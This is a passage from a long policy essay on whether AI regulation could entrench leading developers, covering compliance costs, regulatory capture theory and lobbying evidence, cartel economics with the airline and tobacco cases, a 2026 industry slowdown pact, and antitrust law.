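According to Ryan, the capacity for a plant producing 1.5 million tons of cement a year cost about $350 million. Certification added 1.4 to 2.9 percent to that. In the earlier example of a frontier developer that spends $14 billion a year, $20 million of paperwork adds about 0.14 percent. Even if the true burden were eight times the direct cost, as the highest reading of Ryan's estimates suggests, it would add only about 1.1 percent. To match the 22 percent rise in cement's entry costs, a rule would have to cost the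 developer about $3 billion a year, which a long approval delay might do but a publication requirement would not.

For a startup training a model just above the EU's threshold, the compliance cost estimated earlier is about 8 percent of the rental cost, a larger proportion than certification added to the cost of a cement plant.

Incumbent cement makers had a further advantage because only new plants needed the certification. Under most AI proposals, though, OpenAI and Anthropic would need approval for each new model, just as a newcomer would. Ryan's result would apply more directly to a licensing law that let companies keep selling existing models without a licence.

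A two-person app company with European users had to get their consent to process their data, just as Google did. The main duties in the American state AI laws begin at $500 million in revenue, so the fall in app entry is poor evidence about those laws. It is more relevant to the EU's AI Act, whose strictest category has no revenue test.

An exemption is less able to prevent the shift towards large suppliers of website services, because customers caused it. A bank worried about liability may refuse to buy from an AI developer because the law doesn't require the developer to be audited. The findings on mid-sized firms also apply to AI to some extent. A developer with a few hundred employees that has just crossed a revenue threshold may bear a heavier burden, relative to its wages, than either a startup or an incumbent.

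Cement makers had some protection from distant rivals because moving a ton of cement 500 miles or more cost about $26, when the cement itself sold for roughly $70. Downloading an open-weight model from another continent costs almost nothing, so a licence to train that applied only in the United States would give American incumbents less protection from foreign rivals than cement makers had. It could still deter new American developers. A requirement for approval before sale, by contrast, can cover foreign products too, as the FDA's rules do.

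Governments have other ways to keep foreign rivals out. Ryan notes that cement producers near the Gulf of Mexico won tariffs on Mexican cement. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2012) examines border charges on the emissions from imported cement, which would extend the cost of a domestic carbon rule to foreign producers. A downloaded model doesn't pass through customs, but a government could forbid its contractors to use one, as the two House chairs recommended for Chinese models. A licensing law combined with such a ban would resemble the cement case much more closely than a licensing law alone.

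Approval delays are likely to reduce the value of an AI model by a larger share than the value of a drug, because AI changes faster. FDA reviews took seven months on average even before 1962, but a successful drug could then sell for many years. A frontier model delayed by seven months might lose its entire lead over the best open-weight alternative.

Fast change also weakens some of the conclusions. Ryan assumed that demand for cement didn't grow, but business spending on AI grew about twentyfold in two years, which makes it easier for a delayed entrant to find customers later. Stern's small device firms could avoid the burden of going first by waiting for a larger company to do it. In AI, incumbents mostly go first, so they might face the slowest and most uncertain reviews and make approval easier for those that follow. But if each generation of models made the previous tests obsolete,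 guidance would help newcomers less than it helps device makers.

| Finding | Does it apply to AI disclosure rules? | Does it apply to AI approval or licensing? |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers moved to large suppliers (Johnson and colleagues) | Possibly, for a short time | Yes, especially while few developers have approval |
| A third of apps disappeared (Janßen and colleagues) | No, the finding is doubtful even for apps | No |
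| Entry of new apps fell by half (Janßen and colleagues) | Not where small developers are exempt | Plausibly, without an exemption |
| Higher entry costs reduced the number of firms (Ryan) | Not at the estimated costs | Yes, if existing models escape the rule |
| Approval rules hurt small innovators most (Thomas, Rogers) | No | Yes |
| Testing made buyers willing to buy (*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*) | Weakly | Yes, for buyers who can't judge a model themselves |
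| Mid-sized firms paid the most (Trebbi and colleagues) | Yes, but the sums are small | Unknown |

The drug and device studies deserve the most weight in judging proposals like Amodei's, because they concern products that companies could not sell without an agency's prior approval. But a small device maker may need only a good design and a few million dollars to enter its market, so an approval requirement can easily keep it out. A new frontier AI company also has to raise billions of dollars, so removing an approval rule would help only companies that could raise that much.

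## Regulatory capture and the companies' motives

The larger cement maker in Ryan's study gained from the 1990 certification rule whether or not it had lobbied for the rule. Critics of AI regulation often make the more serious accusation that the leading developers ask for strict rules to keep rivals out. Testing that accusation requires evidence about who influenced a rule as well as about its effects.

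By Wei and colleagues' definition, regulatory capture occurs when industry influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest. Lobbying that improves a law is therefore not capture. If OpenAI persuaded legislators to correct a reporting deadline that no developer could meet, the public would gain too. Nor is it capture when a regulator and a company both want models tested for help with biological weapons because they find the same evidence convincing. The cement rule would count as capture only if the incumbents had secured it at the public's expense.

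The definition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Someone who mainly wants fast innovation may see a licensing law as capture, while someone worried about catastrophe may consider the same law overdue.

### Stigler, Peltzman and Yandle

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that capture is the normal result of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry wants things that only a government can provide, such as subsidies, limits on new entrants, restrictions on substitute products and legal protection for high prices. It tends to get them because its companies each have more at stake than anyone else. If a rule moves $1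 billion a year from 100 million customers to four companies, each company gains $250 million, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists, while each customer loses $10, which is too little for most customers to read the bill.

American aviation is a standard example of regulatory capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline), according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

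Stigler's theory has trouble explaining why industries so often oppose regulation and lose. Sam Peltzman, who had studied the 1962 drug law, offered a correction in 1976. In his model, customers and other groups also bid for a politician's support, even if they bid less effectively than the industry. Let *p* be the price that a regulator allows, *π* the industry's profit at that price, and *S* the politician's support, which rises with profit and falls with price. The politician does best where

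d*π*/d*p* = −(∂*S*/∂*p*) / (∂*S*/∂*π*)

The right-hand side is positive, so profit would rise if the price went up slightly. The regulated price is therefore below the monopoly price.

Suppose an industry's profit is 100*p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the price, so profit peaks at 2,500 when the price is 50. If the politician loses as much support when the price rises by 1 as he gains when profit rises by 20, the best price for him is 40. Customers then pay a fifth less than the monopoly price, but the industry's profit falls by only 4 percent, to 2,400. An industry can therefore make visible concessions and lose little profit. An exemption for small startups might be a concession of this kind, so its presence in a bill doesn't prove that incumbents failed to shape the rest.

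Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, which Andreessen applied to AI in 2023, explains how a profitable rule can also attract sincere supporters. The sincere campaigners (the Baptists) give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, while the profiteers (the bootleggers) contribute money and attend closely to the details. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. These advocates have a receptive audience, since 57 percent of Americans in a Pew poll the institute cites rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25 percent rated its benefits as high.

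But unlike bootleggers, who were already breaking the law and lost nothing from a ban on legal alcohol sales, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to comply with a testing rule themselves. They would profit only if the rule hurt their rivals enough to make up for their own costs and delays.

### Why AI may be easy to capture

Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* to explain why AI is vulnerable to capture. The technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

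Expertise probably matters most. Congress's auditors reported in April 2025 that the federal government was badly short of staff who understood AI and didn't pay enough to attract them. Officials who can't design a test for deception in a model will ask the developers how to do it. A developer that recommends its internal tests may honestly believe they are the best available, but it also already knows how to pass them. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that capture need not involve corruption, and that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out.

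Fast change makes the problem worse, because officials who learn how one generation of models works soon have to learn about the next. The small number of companies makes lobbying easier to organise. If four developers share the benefit of a favourable rule, each has good reason to help pay for the campaign, whereas one of 4,000 could leave it to the others. But the large AI companies have different interests. For example, Nvidia sells chips to developers of open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

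Lobbyists can also gain influence when legislators write laws in a hurry. In 2018 California's legislators rushed through a privacy law to head off a stricter ballot measure funded by a wealthy property developer. According to Dickinson, they relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson opposes most laws written for particular technologies and would rather have courts apply existing law, so he has reason to emphasise such cases.

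Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses the example of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling. Some of its staff accepted meals, gifts and illegal payments from oil companies, and inspectors approved reports without proper checks. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. The government then abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that government interest in extreme AI risks mostly produced voluntary, industry-led schemes and brought governments closer to the companies.

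### What researchers have found about industry influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, for 40 to 60 minutes each. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The researchers asked each expert what the industry wanted from AI policy, then showed them a list of ways to influence that policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers independently classified the answers.

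| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by framing regulation as a threat to innovation | 15 |
| Direct advocacy to policymakers | 13 |
| Influence on academics, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The prestige of companies and their leaders | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

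Wei and colleagues also collected figures on AI lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry organisations hired 85 percent of them. In the same year, 77 percent of the registered meetings that senior European Commission members held on AI were with the industry. These figures show who had access to policymakers, but not whether they asked for stricter or weaker rules.

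Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to limit competition. One of them said companies weren't yet trying to keep rivals out through regulation because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, given how much Anthropic and OpenAI now earn. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. That argument is still reasonable for paperwork, but not for a long approval delay. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy was already captured.

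*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to catalogue these tactics. It lists 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. Birhane and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles: 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 Reuters stories published around major AI summits and negotiations between late 2023 and early 2025.

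They found 249 instances. Common tactics included disregarding existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Both are arguments for less regulation, which fits the fears of the experts in Wei and colleagues' paper better than a campaign for licensing.

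The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose and how they read them. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Two people classified each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and entirely different ones for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion.

Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. Their list also includes "playing victim", meaning public complaints about unfair rules. An open-source developer who correctly warned that a bill would make open release illegal could fit that category. By Wei and colleagues' definition, such a complaint would be capture only if it led to a policy that harmed the public.

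### What the companies have asked for

The companies' conduct partly supports both accusations. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but the company also lobbied the EU not to classify GPT as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict legal duties. This looks more like an effort to choose which regulation OpenAI faced than a campaign for heavy regulation. Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive of AI regulation in private than in public.

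In a March 2025 letter to the White House, cited by Dickinson, OpenAI also recommended banning the models of a competitor, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it called "state-controlled". Security concerns might justify a ban, but it would also remove a cheap alternative to OpenAI's products. In July 2026, however, OpenAI, Meta and Google signed the industry letter defending open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Its chief executive said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models.

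The dispute over state laws is harder to interpret. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* (2025) that companies and governments act strategically because different places have different rules. A company can gain by moving activity to wherever the rules are weakest, but it loses when it has to satisfy many incompatible ones. Separate rules let each government protect its own interests, but they also let companies play governments against one another. Lancieri and colleagues expect this to encourage common rules among groups of countries with similar interests, though national rivalry will work against this.

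Replacing state laws with one federal law could help small developers as well as large ones. If three states each required a different audit costing $5 million, one federal audit at the same price would save a developer $10 million, which matters more to a company with revenue of $600 million than to one with $60 billion. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, it would remove their protections. According to Amodei, most of the industry was still asking Congress to do this in early 2026.

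In a 2025 New York Times essay, by contrast, Anthropic's Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* presented his opposition as an attempt to reduce competition. But when Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October 2026, critics attacked it partly because it would override some state laws. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company, long known for promoting safety, as on the defensive.

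Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded publicly to the criticism. He said the draft took its risk thresholds from California law, that the company would revise the section on state law, and that it was still working out whether its newest ideas could become legislation.

The statement did not satisfy Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who wants much stronger AI regulation. His point-by-point reply to Cimino, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), argued that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state law, and that the government needed to be able to halt a dangerous model before arguing the case in court. He also objected that the government would probably learn what was happening inside a developer only through an evaluator the developer had chosen. The draft seemed to him to put Anthropic's business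 interests first.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said in December that congressional offices had requested the text, that he hadn't read it, and that his team had gone beyond its intended task.

The split between Anthropic and its safety-minded critics doesn't fit a simple alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, in which both sides would support the same bill. If the draft was an attempt at capture, its main aim was a mild federal law, which would do less than a strict one to keep new developers out.

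### Amodei's reply and the critics' answer

Anthropic has responded many times to the charge that it is entrenching itself. Amodei gave the most detailed reply in a post on X on 15 August 2026, responding to the technology investor Gavin Baker. According to Webull's summary, Baker thinks concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and governments could be more dangerous than distributing it widely.

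Amodei called this a false choice. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. He gave three examples. California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047 exempted companies below a certain size, and Anthropic had objected that the threshold in SB 1047 was too low. The federal testing that Anthropic supports would be more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones. Anthropic's preferred plan for slowing AI development would limit the best models but not developers that were catching up. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power whether or not governments regulate it.

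Most of this is consistent with the record, but Amodei was wrong to write that SB 53 completely exempts companies below the threshold. The law requires even small frontier developers to publish release reports and report critical incidents. These duties are light, so the error only slightly weakens his argument.

His third example is more open to dispute. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a rule halves its speed, while a challenger continues at full speed. The challenger draws level after a year, but by then it also has a frontier model, so the same rule slows it down before it can pull ahead. The rule would help companies catch up much more than it would help them overtake the leader. A leader that feared losing its position might accept such a rule, even though it would give up much of its advantage.

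Critics answer that the thresholds don't remove the barrier. *Anthropic Armageddon*, in the Washington Examiner, argues that a ten-person startup cannot bear rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size. This is a weak objection to SB 53, because Anthropic would have spent most of its early years below that law's revenue threshold. It would be a much stronger objection to a release test that applied to every capable model, whatever the developer's revenue.

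Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep its "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of regulatory capture in October 2025. In August 2026, Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

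Not everyone who distrusts the companies opposes regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The same concern applies to the central regulator similar to FINRA that Amodei endorsed, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government agency, but it would also be closer to the companies it supervised.

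### Motive, effect and the signs of capture

Even proof of a selfish motive wouldn't show that a rule was bad. DuPont, then the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them while it was developing substitutes to sell. The limits still protected the ozone layer. And a legislator with no financial interest could write a licensing law that drove out every small developer. The number of firms that survive a rule depends on what it costs to comply and which firms it covers, not on its supporters' motives.

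A company's motives matter when nobody can check its claims, because its support for a rule is much stronger evidence that the rule is useful if the rule would hurt the company. Suppose a proposed rule has an even chance of being useful, meaning that it would make AI safer. If the rule would hurt the company's rivals, and the company would support 90 percent of such rules when they are useful and 80 percent when they are useless, its support raises the probability that the rule is useful only to 53 percent. If the rule would instead hurt the company more than its rivals, and the company would support 50 percent of such rules when they are useful but only 5 percent when they are useless, its support raises the probability to 91 percent.

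Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam (2013) treat capture as a game between a company and its regulator in *Corporations and Regulators*. They expect capture wherever both would gain, and find that it is less likely when regulators have their own sources of knowledge and the public can see what regulators do. Their analysis suggests looking at incentives and the flow of information, which people can often observe, rather than trying to guess what executives are thinking.

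| What to check | Sign that incumbents have captured the rule | Sign that they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Models already on sale | They escape the approval that new models need | They face the same tests |
| Technical standards | They require one company's method and reject equally safe alternatives | Any method that achieves the result is acceptable |
| Approval times | Newcomers wait longer with similar models | Similar models wait about as long |
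| Lobbying | Companies praise the rule in public and seek special exceptions in private | Their public and private positions match |
| Evidence of safety | The regulator relies on what the developers tell it | The regulator can run its own tests |

No single sign is enough to show capture. Newcomers might wait longer for approval because their safety work is worse, and a regulator that relies on developers' evidence may just be short of staff. The Civil Aeronautics Board's record is persuasive because the board refused every new trunk carrier for four decades, under many different members and in a market that was growing quickly.

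Nobody can yet check approval times for frontier models in the United States, because no law there requires approval. If Mowshowitz is right that the government would depend on evaluators chosen by the developers, the October draft would leave it with little independent evidence. SB 53's revenue threshold is evidence against the idea that incumbents captured that law to keep startups out, though the threshold could still be a minor concession of the kind that Peltzman's model predicts.

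Anthropic's support for lighter tests of weaker models puts it at some disadvantage while it leads the market. If Congress wrote such an exemption into a bill, Anthropic's lobbyists would have to defend it or try to narrow it, and their choice would be better evidence of the company's motives than anything Amodei has posted.

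## When a few firms become a cartel

In the worked example of a market that shrinks from four developers to three, customers pay more even though nobody colludes. Premise 4 adds another harm: the remaining developers hold back from competing with one another. This restraint is hard to sustain because each cartel member can earn more by breaking the deal while the others keep it.

### Why members cheat

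Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same product and customers always buy from the cheapest. At the monopoly price, the firms together make a profit of *π* in each period, so each gets *π*/*n*. A firm that cuts its price by a cent wins every customer and makes almost all of *π* for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost and keep them there, so no firm makes a profit after that.

Let *δ* be the weight a firm puts on next period's profit. If *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now, a dollar in the period after that is worth 81 cents, and so on. Keeping the deal is then worth

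(*π*/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*<sup>2</sup> + …) = *π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*))

Cheating is worth *π*. Keeping the deal pays at least as well if

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

To sustain a cartel, ten firms must put a weight of at least 0.90 on future profits, four firms 0.75, and three firms 0.67. A rule that drives out the fourth firm therefore makes a cartel possible only if the weight is between 0.67 and 0.75. If the weight is 0.95, the four firms could already have colluded before the rule, and if it is 0.5, the remaining three still can't.

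The weight depends partly on interest rates, but more on how long rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a delay of one year gives a weight of 0.91. Two petrol stations that can see each other's signs respond within the hour, so their weight is almost 1. If rivals took three years to respond, the weight would be 0.75, and four firms could only just sustain a cartel.

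The formula gives the conditions under which a cartel could last, but many industries that meet them never form one. Competition is also stable at any value of *δ*, because a firm that expects its rivals to cut prices does best to cut its own. The formula assumes that a cheater can serve the whole market at once. A developer short of chips can't, so it has less to gain from cheating. But its rivals are short of chips too, so they can't punish it as severely.

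### What regulation can add

George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's main problem is detecting secret price cuts. A member that loses sales can't tell whether another member undercut it or customers simply bought less. Stigler pointed out that governments often solve this problem for the sellers by opening sealed bids in public and reading out each company's price, which exposes a cheater the same day.

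In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual ready-mixed concrete producers actually charged, hoping to help buyers. Within a year prices rose by 15 to 20 percent. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that neither costs nor demand explained the increase well, and concluded that publishing the prices had probably helped the producers avoid undercutting one another.

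AI safety rules would mostly require reports about risks, and a company can't use an incident report to detect a rival's secret discount. Verification of training would give rivals more useful information. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to every frontier developer, and called this the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable. An evaluator that can assure the public that OpenAI is keeping to an agreed pace can also assure Anthropic. That assurance would help sustain the agreement whether the companies made it for safety or for profit.

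Common standards make products more alike, so colluding companies have fewer terms to agree on. Standards can also exclude a competing product. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court later upheld a verdict against one of them. One antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

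Regular meetings give competitors opportunities to collude. Bruce Yandle feared this would happen in regulatory sandboxes, but competitors can also meet without a regulator. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that, without oversight, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's exclusive consortium for finding security flaws in important software, could become a front for an illegal cartel. Companies may also meet simply to fix software. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, told the US antitrust agencies that the central question was whether a collaboration was likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation.

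The state can help a cartel most by keeping new firms out of the market or penalising companies that stay outside the cartel. Private firms find both hard to do, because high prices attract newcomers that would undercut them.

### American airlines, 1938 to 1978

Congress gave federal regulators control over interstate airlines in 1938. The Civil Aeronautics Board refused every new trunk carrier. It also approved fares, and an airline that charged less than its filed fare broke the law. The board therefore detected and punished price-cutting on the airlines' behalf.

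The Civil Aeronautics Board had little control over flights within a single state. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew only within California, which did not restrict entry by new airlines until 1965. According to figures from Senator Edward Kennedy's 1975 hearings, the 338-mile flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while the 339-mile interstate flight from Chicago to Minneapolis cost $38.89.

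The large airlines replied that California had good weather and unusually heavy traffic, which made flying cheaper. That probably explains part of the gap. But Southwest also charged low fares within Texas, and United matched its small rival's fares in California while charging the board's fares elsewhere. Differences in efficiency between companies can't explain why United priced so differently on the two kinds of route.

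High fares didn't make the airlines very profitable, because the board did not control how many flights they offered. Each airline added departures to win passengers from the others, and by the early 1970s American planes were flying about half empty. The same few companies, protected from newcomers, colluded successfully on fares but not on the number of flights, so closed entry alone was not enough to sustain collusion. The legal control of fares kept prices up, and the ban on newcomers protected those prices from outside competition.

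In 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board let American, TWA and United agree to cut flights on major transcontinental routes. Congress began removing the controls on entry and fares in 1978.

### The tobacco settlement of 1998

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. Each company's payments depended on its future sales, so they worked like a tax on every pack. Americans then bought roughly 23 billion packs a year, so the cost came to about 35 cents a pack.

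The leading companies immediately raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents. Higher costs can explain most of the increase without collusion. But a small manufacturer that had not joined the settlement did not owe the payments and could have sold for much less.

The settlement gave the states a financial reason to protect the largest cigarette makers from competition. If companies in the settlement lost too much of the market to manufacturers outside it, their payments to the states could fall. A state could protect its payments by passing and enforcing a law that made outside manufacturers put money in escrow for each cigarette they sold, as security against future lawsuits. The deposit was about 19 cents a pack in 1999 and was due to double by 2007, before inflation. A manufacturer could get the money back after 25 years if no one had a claim on it.

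At first, the escrow laws let an outsider that sold in only a few states reclaim most of its deposit early, and outsiders' share of the market grew from less than 1 percent in 1997 to about 8 percent in 2003. States then closed this loophole, and the growth stalled. The large companies' payments continued throughout, which suggests that the charge on outsiders did more than those payments to protect the large companies from cheap rivals. States also enforced the laws more strictly over those years, so the change in the refund rule may not fully explain the stall.

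It is less clear whether the cigarette makers formed a cartel. Importers sued New York, arguing that its escrow law supported a cartel. The state won after a trial, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2010. Four companies that face the same tax and little threat from new competitors can charge high prices without agreeing to do so.

### Would the same conditions hold in frontier AI?

| What helps a cartel last | Airlines | Cigarettes | Frontier AI |
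|---|---|---|---|
| Closed entry | The board refused new trunk carriers | New companies could enter but owed escrow | Only under a restrictive licence |
| Control of prices | The board approved fares | None | None proposed |
| Control of other competition | Approved cuts in flights from 1971 | Limits on advertising | Proposed limits on the pace of improvement |
| Detection of cheating | Airlines had to file their fares | Companies reported shipments to an auditor | Evaluators inside developers |
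| Penalties for outsiders | Flying without permission was illegal | Escrow deposits | Possible bans on foreign models |

Frontier AI favours collusion because it has few leading companies, their list prices are public, and rivals can test each new model on the day it comes out. But large customers negotiate privately, and a developer that wins a billion-dollar contract with a secret discount gains a great deal before rivals can respond.

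The companies are also unequal, so their incentives differ. To stay in the cartel, a firm with a share *s* of its profit must give future profit a weight of at least 1 − *s*, so the smallest member is the most tempted to cheat. A firm with 55 percent of the profit needs a weight of only 0.45, but one with 9 percent, which is Google's share of business spending on APIs, needs 0.91. The leaders could offer the smaller firm a larger share, but they would have to negotiate it, and a leader that expected to pull further ahead might refuse.

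Leapfrogging makes a cartel harder to sustain because its members can expect fewer years of cartel profits. Suppose that each year there is a 30 percent chance that one developer pulls far enough ahead to end the cartel. At 10 percent interest, the weight firms put on next year's profits falls from 0.91 to 0.64, too low to sustain a cartel of even three equal firms. Fast growth has the opposite effect, because a firm that breaks the cartel gives up more future profit. If the cartel's profits grew by 40 percent a year, the weight would rise from 0.64 to 0.89, enough for nine firms.

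A limit on the pace of improvement could therefore help firms collude on price even if it excluded nobody. If it cut the yearly chance of collapse from 30 to 10 percent, the weight would be 0.82 without any growth, which is enough for five equal firms to collude. The limit might also make models more alike, and firms with similar products find it easier to agree on a price. But customers switch more readily between similar models, so a firm that undercut the agreed price would gain more.

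An agreement on pace is vulnerable to cheating because developers train models in private. A developer could keep improving a model it had promised to hold back, then release it when the agreement ended. The evaluators Amodei proposes would make this much harder. According to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. A listed company has to publish its revenue regularly, which makes a sudden gain in customers easier to spot, but its investors will press it to keep growing.

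Foreign developers and open-weight models limit what any group of American companies could charge. Even *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Banning Chinese models would remove some of that competition, much as the escrow laws protected the large cigarette makers. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes the view that AI must end up with one supplier. If that is right, several developers would have to collude to charge monopoly prices, and they would be in a weaker position than a single company that owned the only model.

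### The argument over an "AI OPEC"

On 12 September 2026, the four largest AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief soon confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Critics compared the companies to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that sets production quotas to influence oil prices.

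Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, told a conference that the big developers "want to pass cartel-like policy" to shield their models from competition, including open-source models. Information Age reports that he still thought coordinated safety work was needed. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026), two critics of corporate concentration, called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

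Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compared it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in 1975 to recognise three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. By his account there were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The example illustrates well how a regulator can close a market, but it is a poor example of a cartel, because the agencies competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and that competition probably made their ratings more generous.

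Hoffman thinks technology executives are too competitive to sustain a cartel (*An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, 2026). The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were feuding publicly as recently as March (Goldman, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, 2026). Personal hostility is weak evidence against a cartel, though, because OPEC has kept members that were at war with each other. OPEC's members often exceed their quotas, which is a better reason to doubt that rival companies would stick to theirs.

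Mark Zuckerberg declined to join. He said each company was responsible for the safety of its own technology, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also argued that companies could pause on their own and that customer demand pushed them towards safety. Whatever his reasons, a company usually profits most by staying out while its competitors restrain themselves. Meta could catch up while the leaders slowed down, and they would find it hard to maintain a slowdown if it meant losing their lead.

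By the same reasoning, a pact that bound only the leaders should help Cohere and Meta. This complicates the warning, reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as others were trying to catch up. The pact would hurt Cohere and Meta if the leaders also persuaded a government to apply the limits to everyone, or used the time to sign up customers on long contracts.

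Companies might also slow down without a pact. In August, before the public endorsements, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that frontier development seemed to have paused without a formal agreement. This could be tacit collusion, or developers may have been waiting to see what the White House would require under its plan to vet new models before their wide release. A lull of a few weeks is too short to tell these explanations apart.

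Antitrust law might forbid a voluntary pact, as Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). By November Amodei was proposing speed limits set by legislation instead. A government that enforced them would stop the companies from cheating, as the aviation board did with fares, and could bind Meta as well. But the limits would not cover prices, so the developers could still compete on price, much as the airlines competed by adding flights.

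## Agreements to slow AI development under antitrust law

A company does not break antitrust law by slowing its own research or by obeying a statute that orders it to slow down, but competitors may break it by promising one another to slow down. In September 2026 four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that the companies had made such a promise in public.

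### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 covers agreements, written or unwritten. Once a plaintiff proves that an agreement exists, American courts usually apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in some market. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff may respond that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit, and the court then weighs any remaining harm against any remaining benefit.

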